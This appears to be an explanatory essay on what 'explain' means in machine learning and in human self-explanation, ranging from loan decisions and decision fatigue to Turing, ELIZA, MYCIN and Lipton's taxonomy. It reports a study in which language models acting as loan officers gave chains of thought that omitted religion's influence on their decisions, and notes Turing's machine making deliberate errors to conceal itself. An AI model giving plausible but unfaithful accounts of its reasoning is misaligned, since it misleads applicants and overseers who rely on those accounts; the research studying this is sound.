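# Explainability in machine learning and in human self-explanation: what the word means in each

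## What can it mean to explain a decision?

Explainability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand a computer model or its outputs. The subject developed alongside neural networks, programs that learn from examples and that even their makers struggle to understand. It became more pressing as these programs came into use in lending, medicine and law. Philosophers and psychologists have an older interest in how a person explains why she chose something or what she understands. People usually assume that she knows this better than anyone else. Machine learning researchers, philosophers and psychologists all use the verb "explain", but they may not mean the same thing by it.

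A woman applies to two banks for the same loan. One bank uses a trained model, which rejects her application. At the other, a loan officer opens her file shortly after one in the afternoon, reads it for about ten minutes and also rejects her application. She asks both banks why they refused her.

### Causes, reasons and justifications

The loan officer says he refused the applicant because payments on her existing debts take up 43 per cent of her monthly income (lenders call this share the debt-to-income ratio), which he thought was too much. If he is sincere, this is a reason-giving explanation, an account of the considerations he thought counted in favour of refusing.

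Whether the ratio caused the refusal is a separate question. A causal explanation cites a factor that, if changed, would have changed the result. Suppose the officer had approved three applicants with the same ratio before eleven that morning, and would have refused this woman at one o'clock even if her ratio had been 38 per cent. Somewhat lower debts would then have made no difference, but an earlier appointment would have. The time of day is therefore part of the causal explanation, though the officer would never offer it as a reason.

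There is some evidence for causes of this kind. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) analysed 26,501 decisions on requests to ease the terms of existing loans, made in one month by 30 credit officers at a large bank. They estimated that a typical request had about a 36 per cent chance of approval before eleven and about a 32 per cent chance between one and two, and that the chance rose again in mid-afternoon. The bank's software assigned the cases in sequence, so officers could not save the hard ones for midday, and the midday cases were no less likely to end in repayment.

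Baer and Schnall interpret the dip as decision fatigue, a drift towards the easiest choice after long stretches of deciding. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the dip. They did not know when the officers took their breaks, and *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, a study of nurses who rate the urgency of incoming calls, found no support for the idea. The nurses' ratings also shifted over the day, but the researchers thought this was probably because the kinds of calls changed. Whatever caused it, a four-point dip across thousands of files cannot show that one particular applicant would have got her loan at nine.

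A justification, by contrast, is an argument that the decision was right, regardless of what caused it. Suppose the woman stopped paying another lender last year, and the record of this is on a page that the officer never opened. A colleague who finds the page a month later has a good justification for the refusal, though the missed payments had no influence on the officer's decision. The hour, the debt ratio and the missed payments are all truthful answers to the question of why she was refused. People usually don't notice the difference, because in a competent decision the consideration that the officer weighed both caused the refusal and justifies it.

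Philosophers of action draw similar lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, in the light of which someone acts, and from explanatory reasons, which explain why the action happened. One of its examples is a Chancellor who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might act because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Another example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly thinks her unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing. What motivates him is her supposed infidelity, and what explains the killing is the fact that he believes in it. Othello's belief is at least something he could cite if someone pressed him, which makes it a tamer sort of explanation than the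 officer's lunch hour. (Philosophers still dispute whether motivating reasons are themselves causes.)

A causal explanation is in one respect easier to get when the bank uses a model. The bank can run the application again with lower debts and see whether the refusal stands, whereas the officer can't return to the case as if the file were unread. The bank can also put together a justification from its repayment records. A reason-giving explanation is harder to provide, because it describes what someone took to count in favour of refusing, and it is an open question whether a model takes anything to count in favour of a decision.

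American lending rules treat the two refusals differently. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a credit scoring system must disclose factors that the system scored, including every one that was a principal reason for the refusal. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. The time of day is not in that record, so an officer who honestly reports the debt ratio would seem to comply, even if the officer would have approved the application at another hour.

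### Explaining what one understands

The applicant may instead want to know why lenders care so much about debt ratios. She is then asking the officer to explain what he understands about credit risk, the chance that a borrower will not repay. He might tell her that fixed payments leave a household little room when a wage falls or the car breaks down, so a shock that one family absorbs pushes another into default. That answer is not about him, and she can check it against repayment figures. One good sign that it worked is that she can now tell which of two strangers is the riskier borrower. His account of why he refused her concerns a single event at one o'clock, and repayment figures can't show whether it is true.

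A person can understand why a factor matters in general without knowing which factor led to a particular decision, and the reverse is also possible. A trainee loan officer might be able to recite the theory of credit risk but not know what made him refuse a given application. An experienced officer might know exactly which entry in the file stopped her, yet be unable to explain why such entries worry her.

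The CFPB's commentary requires lenders to explain a decision only by naming the factors behind it. A notice may say "length of residence" without explaining how or why that counted against the applicant. A lender must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with creditworthiness is not clear to the applicant. She would then know why she was denied without understanding lending any better.

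Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, make a related distinction between having an explanation and understanding it. On the philosophical accounts they follow, understanding something requires an explanation of it and something else that doesn't depend on the explanation alone. In most of these accounts, this is some relation between the explanation and its audience. Someone can therefore have a correct explanation, and even pass it on, without understanding it. This matters a good deal for explanations of neural networks.

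### Inside the trained model

The simplest credit model is a scorecard. It adds points for income and subtracts points for debts, and an application fails if the total is below a threshold. Anyone who can read the card can see why an application failed. A neural network also does arithmetic, but in stages.

The network takes in the application as a row of numbers, the inputs, which pass to a layer of nodes. Each node has a number, called a weight, for each input. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. Suppose the woman's income is 0.4 and her debts are 0.8, on scales from 0 to 1, and one node has weights of −1 for income and 2 for debts. The node computes −0.4 + 1.6 and passes on 1.2. The results from all the nodes in the layer form a list of numbers, called the activation at that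 layer, which represents the state of the computation at that point. The next layer takes this list as its input, and so on until an output layer produces, for instance, a probability that the borrower will repay.

A training procedure sets the network's weights automatically. It runs through past loans, compares the network's output with what the borrowers did, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations differ from one application to the next.

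The bank can print out every weight, but the woman could not learn from the printout why the model refused her, because no single weight stands for "too much debt". Even the weight of 2 on debts may count for or against her, depending on later layers. A node in the next layer may multiply the 1.2 by −0.7, which reverses the effect of higher debts along this path, and a later layer may reverse it again. In a large network the same debt figure also enters hundreds of other nodes, and how much it matters in each depends on her other figures. Had her debts been 0.1, the node above would have computed −0.2 and passed on zero, and a small rise in debts would not have changed its output.

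Activations are hard to read too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each node takes part in many of them. Technical methods can reveal more about a network than direct inspection does, but they usually involve some approximation.

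A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text, and developers train it further to follow instructions. A bank could give such a model the application in plain English and ask for a decision. Many language models write out some reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can look very much like the loan officer's reply. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the usual test of a chain of thought is whether the answer is right, and the text can pass that test without accurately describing how the model reached the answer. Writing out the steps does help models get more questions right, but the steps may still leave out something that affected the answer.

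### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can succeed or fail in two separate ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example of how the two can differ is a program trained on human-written explanations to justify another model's output. Its explanations will sound right because they resemble what people write, but they may not describe what the other model did.

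*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a loan explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In the experiment, seven language models acted as loan officers on synthetic applications. Two versions of one application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, rejected one and approved the other. Both chains of thought discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was an insurmountable concern in the rejection but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Someone who saw only the rejection would find it sensible, yet neither chain of thought cited religion.

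One such flip could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Two of Google's Gemma models likewise favoured applications in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, mostly without citing tone. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only as a description of these effects, and leave open whether any of them is unfair. Another language model wrote the altered versions, and some of its edits may have changed more than the intended detail. The effects are also small, so in most of these applications the decision did not depend on religion or tone. The debt ratio may well have mattered in the flipped case too, but the explanation is incomplete because it omits religion.

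A loan explanation can be faithful but unreadable. Suppose the bank sends the woman a complete list of the network's weights and connections, her own inputs, and the rule that turns the final numbers into a decision. The refusal follows from this material by arithmetic alone. Erasmus and colleagues count such a list as an explanation, and argue that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. They may be right about the word, but the list would help the applicant little. The larger of the two Gemma models has about 27 billion weights, and reading them at one per second without a break would take her some 850 years.

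The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, held in February 2025 that a company that automatically assesses people's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, communicating an algorithm is not enough, because this is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a causal explanation.

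Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the explanation that comes with it. They also argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system's help, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when an explanation is faithful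 enough for a given use.

The same two terms apply to the loan officer. His reply about the debt ratio is plausible, and it may also be an accurate record of what he considered. But as Šekrst and Geld note of people in general, someone can describe correctly what he considered and still be mistaken about why he reached his conclusion. Whether the officer's reply is faithful therefore depends on whether the woman was asking for his reasons or for the cause. She did not say which, and "explain" can mean either. Which of these does a machine-learning researcher promise when she offers to explain a model, and which does a person promise when he offers to explain himself?

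## What did early AI researchers expect minds and machines to explain about themselves?

On 27 October 1949, a group of scientists and philosophers met at the University of Manchester to discuss whether a mind could be a kind of machine. They included the mathematician Alan Turing, then working with the university's new electronic computer; Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher; and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. They argued about whether anyone could give a complete account of how a mind works, and whether machines were different in this respect. Nobody asked a machine to explain a decision, since machines did not yet make any that needed explaining. The notes of the evening, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, are a rough draft, so the wording may often be the note-taker's.

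### Specifying a mind

The philosopher Dorothy Emmet suggested that the vital difference between minds and machines was that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied that when he did an addition on the blackboard, he consciously followed a method while a neural mechanism operated unconsciously. He thought people should keep the two separate. Someone adding 48 and 37 can report that she added eight and seven to get fifteen, wrote down the five and carried the one. Her report may be entirely accurate about the method without describing her nerve cells.

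Polanyi thought Turing was suggesting that the "semantic function", roughly the mind's grasp of meaning, could ultimately be specified, and objected that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not". Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the programme inside even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

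Polanyi seems to have been thinking of a machine's builder, who has the plans and can specify it, whereas Turing was thinking of an outsider who has only the machine. If an outsider can't find a programme that is certainly there, then psychologists' failure to write down the mind's programme is poor evidence that it has none. This doesn't show that the mind has one, and Turing claimed only that Polanyi's conclusion did not follow. Polanyi answered that any specification of the mind implies elements that remain unspecified, and that accepting someone as a person means accepting unspecified functions. (He later developed this idea into a theory of tacit knowledge.) Someone asked for clarification of the point about undiscoverable programmes, but the notes record no answer.

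Earlier in the evening the physiologist J. Z. Young had asked a more practical question. Physiologists study a system they did not make by stimulating points in it and seeing what happens, and he wanted to know whether the people who built computers did the same. Someone replied that they could apply impulses to a machine in just this way. Turing had already remarked that one may "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason, so it seems that even builders who had the plans did not always know why their machine worked.

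Turing also described a machine with a mechanism for going back over the steps that had led it to a contradiction. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this kind of thing, and Turing said that mathematicians do.

### What Turing asked of a machine in 1950

Goncalves (2020) argues that Turing's test of machine intelligence grew out of a controversy with Polanyi, Jefferson and the physicist Douglas Hartree. Jefferson's part is clear, because *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the test, quotes him at length. In that paper, published a year after the seminar, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which.

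Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". Turing thought that, taken strictly, this demand would make it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, because one would have to be that person to check. In practice, people use an oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, the machine says, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that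 the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if its answers were this good throughout.

An examination like this is a reasonable test of whether the machine understands sonnets, but a much weaker test of whether it knows how it came to write one. "It wouldn't scan" is a justification that anyone who can count syllables can check. A student who had never written a poem could defend the line, which is Shakespeare's, in the same words. Turing's examiner asks only about the poem, whereas Jefferson had also asked for knowledge of the writing.

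The game even rewards a machine for hiding how it works, because the machine can win with plausible answers and might lose if it accurately described how it reached them. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. In one of his sample exchanges, the player waits about thirty seconds and then gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too low.

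Elsewhere in the paper, Turing returned to the difference between the method and the mechanism. He was answering an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, for example, but no rule for when both lights come on together. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality, but he distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can act on and be conscious of, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him.

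Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" attacks the argument that a man with a complete set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, that no man has such a set, and that men are therefore not machines. This is a fallacy, like arguing that Rex is not a dog because every spaniel is a dog and Rex is not a spaniel. The argument becomes valid if it concerns laws of behaviour instead of rules of conduct, since every machine must obey some such laws and a man who obeyed none could not be a machine. But it then needs the premise that there are no complete laws of human behaviour, which no amount of observation could establish.

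The loan officer's policy on debts is a rule of conduct, which he can state if asked. If tired officers really do approve fewer requests after noon, that is a law of behaviour, and he has no special way of noticing it. Turing did not apply this distinction to self-explanation himself, but it fits well. People can report their rules of conduct, but Turing wrote of laws of behaviour that "the only way we know of for finding such laws is scientific observation".

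Turing described a small programme that he had set up on the Manchester computer to show how little observation may reveal. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, given one sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its replies to untried numbers. He does not say whether anybody took up the challenge, but trying every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take about 600 million years. Yet the programme followed exact laws, which Turing could have printed on a few sheets of paper. He had used the same argument against Polanyi, but without a working example.

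In that case at least one person knew the programme, but the last part of the paper considers machines whose programmes nobody would know. Turing proposed writing a simpler programme that imitated a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly through signals that worked as rewards and punishments. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

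Turing thought some readers might find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because the rules by which a machine operates ought to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind". A neural network fits this description quite closely, since training changes its weights but not the arithmetic of its layers. Turing did not regard ignorance of a machine's inner workings as a defect to be repaired. Early in the paper, he said he wanted to allow for machines that work although their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because the builders' methods were largely experimental.

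### Does an explanation remove the intelligence?

Turing went further in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a BBC radio discussion in January 1952 with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He said that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they stop regarding the process as thinking and see it as "unimaginative donkey-work". One might therefore be tempted, he said, to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". On that definition, making a thinking machine would mean making one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how.

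Jefferson supposed Turing meant that nobody knows the wiring of the human brain. Turing said that wasn't what he meant. The builders knew the wiring of their machine, yet it sometimes did something weird that they had not expected. They could have predicted it in principle, but in practice doing so was usually too much trouble.

Turing's remark described how people react to an explanation, and he didn't intend it as a definition of thinking. He had said earlier in the programme that he did not want to give one, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* notes that several listeners complained about this. Newman thought the reaction Turing described was unfair, like that of a visitor to a church in Ravenna who looks at the mosaics through binoculars, says they are only coloured stones with cement in between, and misses the pictures.

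*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) begins, "It is said that to explain is to explain away". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought this was nowhere truer than in artificial intelligence. Once someone explains a program in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer sees a collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible, thinks "I could have written that", and stops regarding the program as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted to produce this reaction.

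ELIZA was a program that carried on typed conversations, and its best-known script made it respond roughly as certain psychotherapists would. It worked by rearranging text. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", take the words between them, and insert them into a ready-made question to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would work for any verb, because nothing in the program represented hatred. If a sentence contained none of its keywords, the program printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier. The longest keyword list Weizenbaum mentions had about 50 words.

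Yet some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which Weizenbaum called "a striking form of Turing's test". He put this down to the users, who credited the program with background knowledge and insight it didn't have. He did not accept conversation as a test of understanding. The crucial test, he argued, is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told. One of ELIZA's main objectives had so far been to conceal its lack of understanding, but a program that was to learn from the people it talked to would have to reveal where its knowledge ended, so that they could supply what was missing.

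Weizenbaum's maxim is doubtful as a general claim about explanation. ELIZA stops seeming intelligent once explained because the explanation shows that its replies don't depend on what the words mean. An explanation of another program might instead reveal a procedure that draws valid conclusions, even though each step is simple.

### Programs as explanations of human thinking

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had spent the previous decade writing programs to explain how people think. They also compared thinking to magic, but they wanted to know how it worked. In *Human Problem Solving*, an account of their theory as it stood in 1970, they recalled that many people in the 1950s had regarded problem solving as almost magical, as though human dignity depended on man's remaining "inscrutable to himself".

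Their first such program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic, using rules of thumb to decide which steps were worth trying. For its harder proofs it typically searched about fifty branches, while an exhaustive search would have had to examine a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. This showed that a few simple operations, such as storing and comparing symbols, are enough to do something that requires thought in a person, but not that people do it the same way. They wrote that predicting that a rabbit will come out of the hat does not explain how it got there. A program explains human problem solving only to the extent that it uses the same processes as people. This is a stricter standard than the imitation game, in which the interrogator sees only the answers.

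Newell and Simon looked for evidence about processes by asking people to think aloud. For a 1961 paper, they gave a student a problem in symbolic logic and a list of rules for changing one expression into another, and recorded what he said as he worked. They gave the same problem to a later program, the General Problem Solver, which printed a trace, a running list of the goals it set and the rules it tried. Then they compared the trace with the student's words.

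The texts matched at several points. The student thought of applying a rule that would have removed half of the expression, but dropped the idea when he noticed that he would lose a letter he needed. The program tried the same rule and discarded the result. The texts differed at other points. The student sometimes dealt with both halves of an expression at once, while the program processed them one after the other. He also went back later and said that he should have applied an earlier rule to one side only, and nothing in the program corresponded to this.

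Newell and Simon treated the student's words as evidence of the order in which he considered things, much as a psychologist might use a record of his eye movements, so he did not need a correct theory of his own mind. (Simon and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson later worked out when such reports can be trusted.) The student mentioned goals and rules, which correspond to the conscious method in Turing's example of the sum. Simon and Newell accepted that watching people solve problems reveals a few broad limits of the underlying system, such as a short-term memory that holds only about seven symbols, but almost nothing else about it. A close match between the two texts would therefore support a claim about the student's method, but many different mechanisms could carry out that method.

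### MYCIN answers WHY and HOW

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University began to build programs that could explain themselves. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections. An expert system contains a specialist's knowledge as a large set of hand-written rules. MYCIN's designers had a practical motive for making it explain itself. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and people seeking advice are more likely to accept a program if it can explain its actions. They add that such a program need not be a psychological model. MYCIN's explanations were meant to describe how MYCIN worked, whether or not a doctor would have reasoned in the same way.

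One of the rules, number 22, concerned a culture, a sample from the patient in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria. Bacteria from a part of the body that is normally sterile suggest an infection, while those from elsewhere may be harmless. The rule has three conditions:

- The sample comes from a site where sterility depends on how someone collects it.
- The person who took it used a recognised method for that site.
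- It is not known whether that person took care.

If all three hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty) that the culture came from a sterile source.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find out whether a source was sterile, it looked for rules with a conclusion about sterility, then tried to establish each rule's conditions, prompting the doctor for anything it could not work out. Suppose it has established the first two conditions of rule 22 and now prompts the doctor to say whether the person who collected the sample took care. The doctor can type WHY instead of answering. The program then prints the two conditions it has established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow. If she types WHY again, it prints the rule one level up, which depends on whether the source is sterile. By repeating the command, she can reach the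 overall goal of the consultation. An early version had only a command that printed the current rule. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, added a stored record of the program's reasoning, which let doctors move up through the levels.

HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion to the reasons for it. The doctor asks how the program decided that the source was sterile, and the program displays rule 22. She then asks how it used rule 22, and it prints the three conditions as facts already established, followed by the conclusion and its strength. Each condition has a number, so she can ask HOW about that condition too.

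These answers are faithful in a way that few explanations are, because the program takes them from a record of what it did. If one of the conditions had been false, rule 22 would have contributed nothing to the conclusion, though another rule might still have reached it. The answers are also readable, because doctors and programmers wrote the rules in terms that doctors use. But rule 22 is rather odd, because it treats not knowing whether someone was careful as strong evidence that the sample is good. Perhaps the specialist thought that recognised methods usually produce clean samples unless someone reports otherwise. MYCIN could not give this or any other reason for the rule, and another WHY would only have produced another rule.

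### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey ran into this problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules and explanation commands to teach medical students. He was surprised by how little the commands could do for a student. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A trace can show that the program ruled out tetracycline because the patient was seven, but it doesn't include the reason for the rule, which is that the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can permanently stain the teeth. A student needs to know this reason to work out when an exception might be justified, for instance if the infection threatens the child's life.

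The order of the conditions could also have an unstated reason. One meningitis rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule did not include this purpose, so the trace could not show it.

In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey describes MYCIN's rules as compressed versions of underlying models of disease, and says the rules can be supported only by going back to those models. He asks for programs to state this support explicitly, along with the structure that relates one fact to another and the strategy for deciding what to consider next. Clancey later recalled that he had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but came to think that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

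Clancey and his colleagues developed NEOMYCIN in the early 1980s. It separated the medical facts from the procedure for making a diagnosis. The rules for the procedure mentioned no particular disease. One rule might direct the program to look for evidence that would distinguish between the leading hypotheses. When a user asked why the program had asked a question, it could therefore describe the diagnostic task that the question served. This helped explain the program's strategy more than the support for its medical facts, because knowing why a question comes next doesn't tell a student why the facts are true.

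William Swartout at MIT had worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous even slightly above the right dose. The program could describe its steps in English but could not justify them, because the programmer had used medical knowledge to write the code without including that knowledge in the program. To solve this, Swartout built XPLAIN, published in 1983, which wrote the advice program itself and recorded the knowledge it used to do so. It drew on facts about causes and effects in the heart and on general principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose when a patient shows a sign that makes the drug more dangerous.

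A doctor might ask why the resulting program needed the patient's blood calcium level. XPLAIN could explain that high calcium makes the heart muscle more likely to fire on its own, that digitalis does the same, and that together they may cause a fatal rhythm. The program therefore reduces the digitalis dose when calcium is high. This explanation justifies the step and also describes how it came to be in the program, which a justification written afterwards need not do. XPLAIN's explanation could still be medically wrong if the facts in the model were wrong.

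Clancey and Swartout had found that even an accurate record of a decision may contain no reason to think the decision is right. XPLAIN supplied such reasons only because people had first written down the medical knowledge behind the rules.

### How much did later research inherit?

Some of the connections between these projects and present-day work on explaining neural networks are well documented. In 2004 Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso described a military training game in which simulated soldiers could explain what they had done. Their paper had "explainable artificial intelligence" in its title, and it presented expert systems for medical diagnosis as earlier programs that had met the same need. The American defence research agency DARPA later used the name for a large research programme. Clancey, who had done some of the early work on expert systems, co-wrote a literature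 review for the programme in 2019 that covers those systems at length.

The documents also support a connection between the earliest episodes. Turing answers Jefferson by name in his 1950 paper, and Weizenbaum mentions Turing's test in his own. Simon took part in both the early comparisons of program traces with spoken thoughts and the later psychology of verbal reports.

Other parts of this line of influence are much less certain. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a widely read attempt to sort out what researchers mean by "interpretability", cites neither Turing nor the work on expert systems. That doesn't prove there was no influence, since ideas also travel through textbooks and conversation, and Lipton was writing about models that learn from data. But it does show that an influential paper could set out the whole problem again without citing the older work.

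Turing's unpredictable programme closely resembles what engineers now call a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. His ignorant teacher resembles someone who trains a neural network. Neither resemblance shows that Turing influenced machine learning. Young suggested in 1949 that one might stimulate points in a machine and see what happens, and researchers now change the internal states of neural networks for the same purpose. But this is an ordinary method in physiology, so the two groups could easily have borrowed it separately.

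The explanation methods developed for expert systems were also hard to apply to trained neural networks for a technical reason. MYCIN could print rule 22 because somebody had written it in words that a doctor would recognise. A neural network's weights are set by training, so a trace of its arithmetic would contain no such rule. Researchers who wanted to explain such a network first had to decide what an explanation should contain instead of a rule.

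## What do machine-learning researchers mean by explainable and interpretable?

Researchers still disagree about what should replace MYCIN's printed rules, and about how the terms "interpretable" and "explainable" relate. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, describes three views in the literature. Some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition for explainability, since people who can see how a model works can already explain its outputs. Others say every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The rest use the two words interchangeably.

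Applied researchers who separate the words often use "interpretability" for how well people understand a model's inner workings, and "explainability" for the ability to give a reason for a single output afterwards. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for industry, and *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) both make this distinction. In 15 interviews with people from industry and universities for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten interviewees agreed that interpretability refers to understanding the model itself. On this usage, a short scorecard is interpretable, while a neural network whose outputs come with reasons is only explainable. But papers don't use the words consistently. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about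 interpretability and vice versa, and even its authors, who are specialists, find the literature hard to follow.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Asking what a particular model or method gives people is safer than relying on either label. In the classic paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that researchers were using "interpretability" to mean several different things. He divided these into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about an output but does not necessarily show how the model produced it.

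Lipton's strictest form of transparency is simulatability. A model has it if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The refused loan applicant could do this with a scorecard of six lines, but not with one of 5,000 lines or a network of a million weights. Lipton therefore argues that neither linear models (which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results) nor decision trees are interpretable by nature, and that a small neural network may be more transparent than a huge tree.

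Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A scorecard that subtracts 20 points for a late payment meets this requirement, but the network's node with weights of −1 and 2 does not. Even an intuitive weight can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

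Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but when Lipton was writing they could not prove this for deep neural networks. Such a proof might reassure a bank that plans to retrain its model every month, but the applicant could not learn from it why she was refused.

Some real credit scores come fairly close to transparency in all these senses. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and FICO's inputs include a debt ratio and the number of late payments. One drawback is that borrowers who know how a score works can manipulate it, for instance by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more.

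Post-hoc explanations come in four common kinds. For the loan model, a text explanation might be a sentence from a second program trained to write like loan officers. A visualisation might map the application near others that the network represents similarly. A local explanation describes how the network behaves for applications very like this one, and an explanation by example shows the applicant past borrowers whose applications produced similar activations in the network. None of these changes the network, so the bank loses no accuracy. Which kind would help the applicant depends on what she wants. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions a refused borrower who may hope to strengthen her next application or contest a false premise.

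Lipton also applied his categories to people, and wrote that "humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency". Nobody can step through the loan officer's calculation, say what each of his nerve cells contributes, or prove what he will learn from next year's defaults. Lipton argued that any interpretability people have is post hoc, as when they justify a decision in words or a doctor cites earlier cases to support a treatment. He added, without citing experiments, that "for all we know" people may decide by one process and explain by another.

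These remarks show that it is a double standard to call the officer interpretable because he can give reasons, but the network a black box because nobody can follow its workings. Lipton warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end up with misleading ones, so he didn't conclude that such explanations are good enough for machines. He compared the problem to admissions decisions in which praise for "leadership" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

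### Models that people can read

The best-known argument for transparency comes from a mid-1990s hospital project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking by risk and 0.5 is chance.

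A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real in the records, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. But a hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent them home.

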